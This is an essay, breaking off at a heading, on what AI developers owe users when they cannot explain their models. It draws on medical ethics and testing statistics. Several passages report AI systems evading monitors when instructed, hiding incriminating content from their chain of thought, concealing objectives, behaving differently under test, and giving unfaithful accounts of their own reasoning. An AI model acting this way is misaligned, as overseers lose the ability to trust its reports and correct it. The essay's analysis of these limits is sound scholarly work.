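# What AI developers owe users in explanation when they do not understand their own models

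## What developers know about their models and what they do not

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. The company that trains a model is its developer. An organisation, such as a bank or hospital, that builds the model into a service is a deployer, and the person who uses that service is the user. One company is often both developer and deployer.

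Developers can explain only part of how their models produce text, and any account of what they owe users has to start from what they do know. They might owe users good evidence of how well the product performs, reasons for its answers, or a frank statement of what the company does not know. Some hold that users need none of this, so long as competent outsiders examine the model on their behalf. Doctors have faced a similar problem for much longer, since they have often prescribed treatments before anyone knew why they worked.

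### How training produces a model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In the first stage of training, software feeds the network passages of text, cut into words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose a medicine leaflet runs "do not take these tablets with" and the next word is "alcohol". If the network gave "alcohol" the probability *p*, the software scores the guess with a loss, *L* = −ln *p*. A probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Calculus then supplies, for each weight *w*, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the software makes that change:

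*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages adjust the weights in much the same way but score something else. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, people or other programs grade them, and the software shifts the weights so that answers with higher grades become more probable. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer.

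Developers design only part of a model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers set the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. The model's internal mechanisms emerge from these. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly says that the company's researchers design the rules of training, not the behaviours that result.

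A developer has every weight and every line of the training code. It can rerun the calculation behind an answer and record each intermediate number. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability research, points out in its post *On optimism for interpretability* that everything that happens in the network is there to observe, but researchers do not know how to look.

In ordinary software, the code explains what the program does. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, to use Amodei's example, a programmer wrote code for that, and another programmer can find it. The code that trains a language model contains the procedure described above, with no lines about tipping, French or painkillers. The model's abilities lie in its weights, which are unlabeled, and examining the network piece by piece does not help much. Each neuron (a unit that combines many inputs into one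 number) connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to take part in several unrelated functions. Researchers call this overlap superposition. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an Anthropic information sheet for business customers, compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until they are combined.

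Training can produce methods quite unlike anything a programmer would have written. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. Nobody at the company designed this method. When researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one instead.

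### Training, behaviour and mechanism

A developer may know three different things about a model: how the company made it, how it behaves in tests, and how it works inside. The developer knows the first almost completely, although it may publish little of it. The second is behavioural evidence, which testers gather by giving the model inputs and recording its outputs. The third is mechanistic understanding, or knowledge of which internal parts produce a behaviour, and how. A drug maker can be in the same position if it has full manufacturing records and good trial results for a pill but doesn't know how the pill works in the body.

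OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two short paragraphs on data and training, followed by many tests of behaviour. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and limits. Testers tried to talk the model into giving dangerous help. They also planted malicious instructions in material that the model would read during a task, and Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

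Test results allow a developer to compare models and notice when a new version is worse. But any set of tests is a sample, and its results are most reliable for cases like those in the sample. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The company also cautioned that it had built some of its test sets from unusually hard cases, so their error rates do not describe ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, may also make its behavior under test a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Deceit is even harder to test for from the outside. Amodei compared it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

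A chain of thought is text that the model produces, so it is behavioural evidence, even though it can look like a view of the model's internal workings. It can be very informative, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor had and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

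Mechanistic understanding sets a higher standard. In research on sparse circuits, OpenAI trained small models in which most weights are zero, and isolated the few connections that determine whether a line of code should end in a single or double quotation mark. Those connections could perform the task without the rest of the network, and the model failed without them. Researchers can meet this standard for simple behaviours in small models, but for only a fraction of what a commercial model does.

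### The developers' admissions

AI companies openly acknowledge how little they understand their models. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, though the history of medicine makes that claim doubtful. A month earlier, Anthropic had described the strategies its models learn as inscrutable to their developers. Its sheet for business customers states that "nobody understands how large language models work". In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers wrote of neural networks that "we still understand very little about how they work". Academics say similar things. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared a model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water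 and weed around without knowing how it works.

In *Behind the Curtain*, a September column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that the makers of AI admit they cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it. That wording is the columnists' own, and the statements they quote need careful reading. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", but Altman was speaking of AI's effects on the world, which a company could fail to understand even if it fully understood its model. They also quote Alex Mallen as saying that developers are "sort of growing" their models, but he works at Redwood Research, a safety research group, not at a developer.

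When Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of tools for looking inside models, it said it hoped researchers would use them to find discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. That search would have little point if developers could already detect these discrepancies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models for alignment, or whether they keep to the aims their developers intended, "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques.

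Hubinger's remark points to a change since 2025, when developers mainly admitted to not understanding how their models work internally and could still fall back on testing behaviour. By autumn 2026 they were expressing doubts about that testing too. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company said its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result". The same filing also warned that models may come to do autonomous work faster than human reviewers can monitor it, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

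There are reasons to discount some of this. Amodei was arguing for more research of a kind that Anthropic does, and a company about to sell shares lists every risk it can think of, partly as a defence against later lawsuits. Still, telling customers that nobody understands the product can hurt a company, and the technical grounds (unlabelled weights, overlapping functions) do not depend on anyone's sincerity. Researchers do disagree about how poorly models are understood. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire now holds that most neurons are readable, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees. Even if Cammarata is right, reading single neurons falls well short of explaining how a great many of them combined to produce a particular answer.

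Anthropic and OpenAI addressed these statements to investors, business customers and readers of research papers. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask a question may never see them.

### Four meanings of "explain"

Doctors know far more than the patients who bear the consequences of treatment, so they are expected to obtain informed consent, which is a capable person's voluntary agreement after hearing what matters to the decision. Writers on medical ethics commonly divide it into disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and capacity. *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (Menon, Omar and colleagues, 2024) describes how these work in American clinics. The physician explains the risks and benefits of a treatment and the alternatives to it (disclosure), in language that a middle-school pupil could follow, and invites questions (understanding). The patient may refuse (voluntariness)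 and must be competent to decide (capacity). Menon and colleagues see the same imbalance of knowledge between the builders of an AI system and its users. The parallel is imperfect, because builders often know nearly as little as users about how the system works.

What a developer should disclose depends on what the user is asking for, and "explain" is an ambiguous word. Menon and colleagues list several things that people may want to know about a model, including how it works in general, how it reached a specific result and what data went into its training. Four meanings matter here: how the system works in general, why it gave a particular output, how well and how safely it performs, and what its developer does not know about it.

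Suppose someone with a prescription for one medicine has just bought another at a pharmacy and asks a general-purpose chatbot whether the two can be taken together. The chatbot says they can, and adds that the medicines act on different systems of the body.

The developer can truthfully explain much about how the system works in general. It trained the model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained it further on graded answers. No pharmacist wrote the reply and, unless the service looked something up during the conversation, the reply did not come from a database of drug interactions. The developer cannot say how the model represents medicines internally, or whether it reached "yes" by combining facts about the two drugs or by repeating a passage from its training text. Researchers can sometimes answer such questions in simple cases. Anthropic found that when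 its model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses Texas as an intermediate step and does not merely repeat a memorised answer, but nobody has done similar work for every pair of drugs.

If the person wants to know why the chatbot gave this particular answer, a developer that has kept records can produce the exact wording of the question, any standing instructions from the deployer, any web pages the service retrieved, and the chain of thought. It can also rephrase the question and see whether the answer changes. But it cannot say what in the network turned the question into a "yes", and it cannot vouch for the reason the chatbot gave. That reason is a post-hoc explanation, an account made after the fact, and it is a faithful explanation only if it describes the process that produced the output. The remark about different systems of the body might be correct pharmacology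 and still have had nothing to do with the answer, just as a model can describe carrying the one, a correct way to add, without having added that way. Physicians have a milder form of the same problem. Menon and colleagues observe that physicians' account of a decision may be partly a justification they construct afterwards.

Anthropic found that its model declines to answer by default, and that recognising a familiar name switches this default off, sometimes when the model has no further information about the name. In those cases, it invents a fluent answer. A familiar drug name may have had that effect in this conversation. The developer could find out, if at all, only by tracing the computation, which in 2025 took researchers a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words.

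Performance is easier to establish. The developer can report how the model scores on tests of health questions and whether it does better than the previous version. But these scores can be wrong. OpenAI had to correct Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test built from health conversations, after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. A good average score also does not give the probability that this answer about these two medicines is right. To estimate that, the developer would need tests that include such questions as people really ask them, without mentioning the dose or the kidney disease.

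The developer can truthfully tell the person that it does not know what internal process produced the answer, that it cannot confirm that the chatbot's stated reason was the real one, and that its tests do not cover every pair of medicines or every patient. It could say this today without new research. It could not truthfully say that the model is a complete mystery, since researchers have worked out some of its mechanisms and testers have measured much of its behaviour. It also could not list every gap in its knowledge, because some appear only when a model fails in a way that nobody had thought to test.

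## The view that tested performance is enough

On one view, these gaps need not matter to the person with the two medicines, who wants a correct answer. The way to learn how often a chatbot is right is to test it. A developer that has tested its model thoroughly and reports the results honestly has therefore done its duty, even if it knows very little about how the network works inside.

The view is most fully worked out in medical ethics. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls it the Validation View. It holds that a clinician may use an opaque system's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. The rival Explanation View also requires the clinician to have a post-hoc explanation of why the system produced that output. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University,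 gave the Validation View its best-known defence in 2019. He was writing about systems that help doctors diagnose and predict, some years before the public had chatbots.

### London's argument

London thinks it is reasonable in some fields to expect experts to justify their advice by pointing to causes. A structural engineer, for example, can say what loads a bridge must carry, how the steel will behave and why the span cannot be longer. Such explanations are worth having because engineers know almost all the causes that matter.

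He argues that medicine is not like that. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still cannot say how lithium steadies mood. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol on electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective for severe depression although "we have no idea how it works". Doctors' own judgement can be just as opaque. When a doctor gives a frail patient a lower dose than the trials used, she draws on experience she cannot fully explain, and an equally qualified colleague might choose differently.

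The next premise is that doctors' theories, when they had them, were often wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, and stopped only after trials showed the theory was false. In a trial of beta-carotene and retinol, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most had a plausible theory behind them. London infers that when knowledge of causes is patchy, a careful trial is a better guide than an explanation. He cites Aristotle's advice not to demand a reason in every subject, since in some it is enough to establish the fact.

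The last step is that insisting on explanations can do harm. If an opaque system detects more tumours than a simpler one that doctors can follow, a hospital that chooses the simpler one will miss more tumours. London called it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without evidence of some benefit that makes up for the losses.

London attached conditions to this view. Hospitals should use a system only for the tasks it has been validated for, much as a drug is approved for particular uses. Developers should test it on data from several settings and compare it with existing practice in trials that measure what happens to patients, and someone should keep checking it afterwards. A general-purpose chatbot can't easily meet these conditions, because it answers questions about medicines, contracts and car repairs, and no developer has validated it for all of them. By London's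 standard, the developer would have to tell the person with the two medicines whether it had tested the model on questions of that kind, and discourage such questions if it had not.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar position with a different argument. They doubt that explanations would be enough to justify trust, even if developers could supply them. Suppose one program classifies photographs of moles, and a second produces a heat map of the areas that supposedly led the first to report a melanoma. The picture is appealing, but the doctor has no reason yet to believe that it represents what the classifier did, and the second program is as opaque as the first. Durán and Jongsma would rather look for grounds for trust outside the algorithm. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's result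 if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this comes from comparing the system's output with known solutions and experimental data, checking that results do not depend on some quirk of the model, reviewing its past successes and failures, and drawing on the judgement of experts. Hospital staff may therefore trust a chemotherapy dose from a system with a good enough record without following the calculation.

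*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), a study of interpretable models in healthcare, describes these writers' shared reasoning as a consistency argument. They argue that people should judge machine-learning models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, so if doctors may use a drug that nobody can explain, they may also use a model that nobody can explain. On this view, an explanation is valuable only if it makes a system perform better or gives people sound reasons to trust it.

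Durán and Jongsma do not claim that reliability settles what to do. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both are putting safety first. The prediction justifies believing that the baby is at raised risk, but the doctors still have to decide how to act on that belief. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of the argument compelling but challenged it on this gap between justified belief and justified action.

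### Aspirin, lithium and anaesthesia

The historical premise is largely right, though the histories differ in ways that matter.

In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported to the Royal Society that he had treated about fifty people for fevers with powdered willow bark. He had thought of willow partly because it grows in damp places, where fevers were common, and he believed that remedies lay close to the causes of disease. His theory was wrong, but the bark contains a chemical relative of aspirin. The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, based on clinical experience and without anything like a modern trial. People had been taking aspirin for 72 years when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation.

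Lithium treatment also began with a mistaken theory. John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that a toxic substance in the body caused mania. While injecting guinea pigs to test this idea, he noticed that lithium salts made them placid. He gave lithium to ten patients with mania and reported in 1949 that all had improved. He had no control group, and one of the ten died of lithium poisoning within about a year. Much better evidence came in 1970, when Danish researchers took 84 patients who were doing well on lithium and secretly switched some of them to a placebo. Over five months, 21 of the 39 patients on placebo relapsed, compared with none of the 45 who stayed on lithium. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium inhibits, but they disagree on which of these effects, if any, steadies mood.

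General anaesthesia needed no such trial. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital, and a surgeon operated on the man's neck while he lay quiet. Surgeons in Europe were using ether within months. Around 1900 two scientists, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton, separately found that anaesthetics that dissolve more readily in fat are more potent. For most of the twentieth century, researchers took this to mean that anaesthetics work by disturbing the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics could act directly on a protein with no fat present, and researchers turned their attention to proteins. Scientists now know the main target of some injected anaesthetics. They know less about the inhaled gases, and they still have not settled how any of these drugs removes consciousness.

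These cases show that doctors can use a treatment well without understanding it. They give less support to the idea that medicine relied on careful testing instead, since doctors used lithium for two decades before its best early trial. A chatbot's failures are also harder for users to notice. If ether fails, the patient wakes up and the surgeon knows at once. A wrong answer about two medicines reads just like a right one, and the person who relies on it may never connect it with what happens next. A chatbot therefore needs something closer to the lithium trial, a comparison designed in advance.

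### How many drugs lack a known mechanism

Defenders of opaque AI sometimes suggest that medicine is full of unexplained drugs. An often-cited figure is that the primary target (the main molecule, usually a protein, on which a drug acts) is supposedly unknown for 7% of approved drugs. Another is that the mechanism of action is poorly defined for as many as 18%. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) traced both figures to earlier reviews and then searched for the missing targets.

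The researchers started with 1,382 approved drugs in DrugBank, a public database, which listed no primary target for 127 of them. They set aside 49 of these, such as drugs for use on the skin and drugs that do not act on proteins, which left 78, or 5.6% of the 1,382. They then used software to compare each drug's structure with molecules known to bind to more than 2,500 targets, and searched the literature for confirmation. After this work and an update to the database, only 13 drugs had no sensible target. In a worldwide list of 1,431 drugs, the number without one fell from 352 to 44. Most of the missing targets were already in the scientific literature, but nobody had entered them in the databases.

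So researchers know more about how drugs work than the figures suggest, though the search did not reduce the 18% to 13 drugs. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues warn that finding a target does not demonstrate a mechanism, because a drug may bind to a protein but work through something else. They could find no reasonable target for some drugs, including metformin, one of the most widely prescribed in the world. They also found a false explanation in reference works, which listed two families of receptor as the targets of the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide. In the laboratory, the drug had almost no effect on either.

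*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require a known mechanism if a drug shows safety and some efficacy. But for most drugs, pharmacologists can name the molecule where the drug's effect begins. Developers can seldom do as much for a behaviour of a commercial language model, so the fair comparison is with lithium and metformin, which are unusual because that molecule has not been settled.

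### The trial of heart-rhythm drugs

The best evidence for London's distrust of theory comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed such drugs because they reasoned that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

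Researchers tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). They recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. After confirming that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo, without the patient or doctor knowing which. They stopped testing encainide and flecainide early. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people in the treated group and 16 in the placebo group.

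The theory correctly predicted that the drugs would suppress extra beats, but it was wrong about what would follow, and further reasoning about heart rhythm had not revealed the error. Doctors before CAST also had test results, which showed that the drugs reduced extra beats. CAST revealed the error because its researchers counted deaths. A developer that reports scores on health questions is also measuring a proxy for what matters to users, which is whether they come to harm after following the advice.

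A good trial can also mislead if people apply its results to cases it did not test. A recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors applied the CAST findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered.

### What a clean test record can establish

CAST needed only about 1,500 patients to detect the harm because it was common, but rare failures are much harder to rule out.

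Suppose a tester puts *n* questions to a model, drawn independently and at random from those that users ask, and the model gives no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

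*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 tests, the statistical rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers at about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. The results are therefore still compatible with about 1,000 dangerous answers in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean answers. A pharmacist who spent one minute checking each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A large company could pay for that, but it would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the model.

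The rule also favors the developer because it makes three assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that the tests are independent, but a tester may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions than from the 30 questions alone, in which case the bound is closer to one in ten. It also assumes that the graders notice every dangerous answer and that the test questions resemble those people really ask.

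None of this refutes London, who never claimed that tests could show a system to be free of faults. Drug trials face the same limit. Even if none of CAST's 755 treated patients had suffered a particular side effect, it could still have affected one patient in 250, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. But the calculation does show what an explanation could add to testing, which can only check cases one at a time. A correct account of how something works also covers cases that nobody has tried, so an engineer who understands a bridge does not have to drive every possible lorry across it.

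### Advice that a doctor cannot explain

Holm accepts that validation can justify a doctor in believing what a system reports, but argues that it is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. In an example he takes from other writers, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the side effects. She wants to know why this is likely to turn out better than the alternatives. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but that does not help her weigh the recommendation against what she cares about. Explanations also have practical benefits. A patient who understands a frightening diagnosis may be less likely to deny it, and patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to keep to their treatment.

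London's defenders can reply that psychiatrists already have such conversations about lithium. But a psychiatrist who cannot say how lithium works can still say why she chose it for this patient. She knows his diagnosis, what sort of people took part in the trials and how many of them relapsed. If an opaque system had made the choice, she would not know which facts about him had influenced it. The comparison with lithium confuses two kinds of ignorance. Doctors have long put up with not knowing how a treatment works in the body, but opaque systems also keep them from knowing why it was recommended to a particular person.

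Durán and Jongsma partly answer this by arguing that a doctor needs to be able to explain the treatment and its implications, but not the algorithm. The system could offer a ranked list of suitable treatments instead of just one, with the risks of each, and the patient could choose according to her own values. The doctor can also look up trials of the treatments the system suggests and, if they support a treatment, give her own reasons for recommending it.

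This works well when a doctor is there to supply the missing reasons. Someone asking a chatbot about two medicines has to ring a pharmacist or read the leaflet to get them. Evidence of tested performance is therefore a better defence of a chatbot whose suggestions people can check than of one whose answers they simply follow.

### Accuracy and what happens to patients

Hatherley and colleagues dispute London's argument by appealing, as London does, to the welfare of patients. A more accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well, and they may not. Experts tend to reject an algorithm's advice even when it has a good record, and are more likely to do so when they find the algorithm opaque. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore save more lives than a more accurate one that they ignore. Some doctors also want something other than accuracy. In a study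 of pathologists that Hatherley and colleagues describe, some participants wanted the system only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves.

They also question whether making a model understandable has to make it less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that with structured data, such as the entries in a medical record, simple models that people can read often do as well as opaque ones. If she is right, London's hospital may not have to choose between detecting tumours and understanding its software. Her argument is much weaker for chatbots, because researchers can so far read the circuits of only small language models.

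The objection shows that an accurate system may not benefit patients, but it takes more evidence to show that explanations would help. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer research and care, reports that explanations may raise clinicians' trust in AI, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how they are presented and understood. A trial could settle whether readable systems lead to better outcomes by giving some doctors a readable system and others an opaque one, then comparing how their patients do. London had already asked for trials that measure outcomes, and he objected only to preferring simplicity without such evidence. Some evidence about what the public wants also supports his view. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other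 fields.

London himself discusses a harder case for his view. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it rated those with asthma as lower risk than others. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home might have sent away the patients who most needed treatment. London replies that the network was correct about the risk of death under existing care, and that nobody had validated it for any other decision. That is true, but the mistake would have improved the network's score in a test on further records from the same hospitals. The researchers caught the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same data, contained a rule about asthma that they could read. They might also have caught it in a trial, after some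 patients had been harmed.

### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in 2019 that society builds up "intellectual debt" when it uses answers without explanations and puts off understanding them. One unexplained drug adds only a small debt. The problem grows as unexplained things multiply and interact, because people who do not know how each one works have to discover the bad combinations by trial and error.

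Nobody will run a trial of every pair of medicines, because the 1,382 approved drugs in DrugBank make about 954,000 pairs, even before considering doses or a third drug. Pharmacists can still warn about many untested combinations because they know something about mechanisms. If one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down another, the second may build up in the blood to a dangerous level. The person asking the chatbot is relying on this kind of knowledge, whether the model has learned to apply it or only repeats what others have written. Deployers may also combine AI systems, for example by connecting a model to a search engine and to a second model that checks its answers. Tests of each part will not reveal everything that the combined system may do.

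A defender of testing can answer that it is often worth using something before anyone can explain how it works. If doctors had refused to prescribe aspirin until Vane explained how it worked, three generations would have gone without it, and waiting would not have sped up his discovery. A deployer can also test the combined system, as doctors run trials of drugs in combination. That answer is good for a few combinations that stay the same for years, but it is less convincing for AI services, whose developers and deployers change the parts every few months.

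### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs, before doctors in Germany and Australia linked the defects to the drug and the company withdrew it in November 1961. Scientists took another half-century to work out how the drug caused the defects. In 2010 Japanese researchers found that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon. In 2018 two research groups showed that this binding leads cells to destroy another protein, SALL4, which embryos need to form limbs.

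Defenders of testing can fairly cite thalidomide as support, even though it looks like a warning against selling drugs nobody understands. Nobody in 1957 could have worked out the mechanism, but the company could have tested the drug properly in pregnant animals before selling it to pregnant women. Researchers later produced birth defects in rabbits similar to those it had caused in children. A rule that drugs must have an explanation of how they work would have kept thalidomide off the market, along with aspirin, lithium and ether. American regulators approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, with strict precautions against pregnancy. The mechanism was still unknown, but doctors knew what the harm was and who was at risk.

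They knew it, however, because children had already been injured. A company that tested the drug carefully, but only on rats and mice, could have concluded that it was safe, because those animals are largely resistant to the harm. The discoveries of 2010 and 2018 helped explain that resistance. They also allow chemists to check whether a related compound destroys SALL4 in human cells before anyone takes it. Developers have no comparable check for most of the harms a chatbot might do, so they depend on somebody having thought of the right test.

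## The view that people are owed reasons

Suppose a woman applies online for a €10,000 loan to buy a van for her business, and the bank's software turns her down within a minute. The bank has tested the software and can show that it predicts defaults better than its loan officers did. She may accept this and still want to know why the bank refused her, since the software's average accuracy doesn't explain the decision in her case. The software may have used a record that belongs to somebody else, or she might qualify in six months if she paid off a credit card.

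On the view that people are owed reasons, the bank must be able to give her its reasons. If it cannot, because nobody knows what in the software led to the refusal, it should decide without the software. Philosophers have defended this view by appealing to people's interest in knowing the rules that govern them and to what makes it reasonable to trust a company. Cynthia Rudin adds that opaque software is often unnecessary.

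### Knowing the rules

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model for rating its teachers, and officials used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its details were secret. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how officials could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to those who decide about them and to act on the rules that apply to them. Someone who knows that a lender dislikes high debt can pay some off before applying. Someone who knows why the lender refused her can point out a mistake, and people who know the rules can argue for better ones. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the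 charge, so he can neither prove his innocence nor know what he should have done differently.

An important interest is not automatically a right, so Vredenburgh also asks whether explanations would protect it better than the alternatives, and whether everyone could reasonably accept the burdens of providing them. She limits the argument to institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid.

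One alternative is to give people evidence of unfairness instead of explanations. Vredenburgh tests this on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs that required personality tests and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known how to interpret it. To contest the decision, they would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant.

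Her demands are modest in cost. She thinks an institution owes people a high-level description of its rules and the reasons for them, with free help from an expert, such as a welfare caseworker, for those who need it. It does not have to trace how each output was produced. For instance, the Australian government sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work because its software spread their yearly income evenly over the year. Once campaigners had publicised this method, recipients could see what was wrong with their notices without an account of each calculation.

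Some systems may be too complex for anyone to state their rules accurately. Vredenburgh would rule out such a system if it imposes serious harms or withholds things people are entitled to, and they have no chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, she would accept a more abstract explanation. Her argument could therefore forbid an opaque system that cuts off welfare payments but permit one that sorts job applications.

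### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, begin their argument with informed consent. When a person consents to a company's use of her data, she relies on an explanation the company gave beforehand. But a company that uses machine learning often cannot predict what its model will infer from her data or how the company will later use the data. In those cases, she cannot give informed consent if it requires a full explanation in advance.

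Kim and Routledge propose a different understanding of informed consent online, which some people have concluded is dead. They draw it from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work on medicine. A company that asks for consent invites people to trust it with matters neither side can foresee. Accepting is reasonable only if they have some evidence that the company will answer for what it does, and its readiness to explain itself afterwards provides that evidence. Kim and Routledge infer that the company owes a "remedial" explanation to anyone it harms. It also owes an "updating" explanation to anyone whose data it uses, harmed or not, because people need new information to decide whether to keep trusting it.

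Kim and Routledge apply this view to a dispute over the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times as high as that of his wife, Jamie Hansson, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Apple's customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs said it did not base decisions on factors like gender, but a model can discriminate by gender without having it as an input if other inputs are correlated with it. Kim and Routledge argue that Jamie Hansson should have learned which features of her application led to her limit. Without such details, it is hard to say what needs correcting or who should correct it. Money alone would not be an adequate remedy either, because a genuine apology includes an account of what happened.

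The weakest premise is that only readiness to explain can give this assurance. A company's past conduct or a regulator's inspections can also be evidence that the company deserves trust. Kim and Routledge suggest that a government body could receive explanations on the public's behalf. Readiness to explain is also poor evidence if the explanations may be false, and Kim and Routledge concede that researchers have not settled what a good explanation of a neural network is. They show that a company asking for trust should be prepared to account for itself, but not that it must always do so to the individual user.

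### Models that people can read

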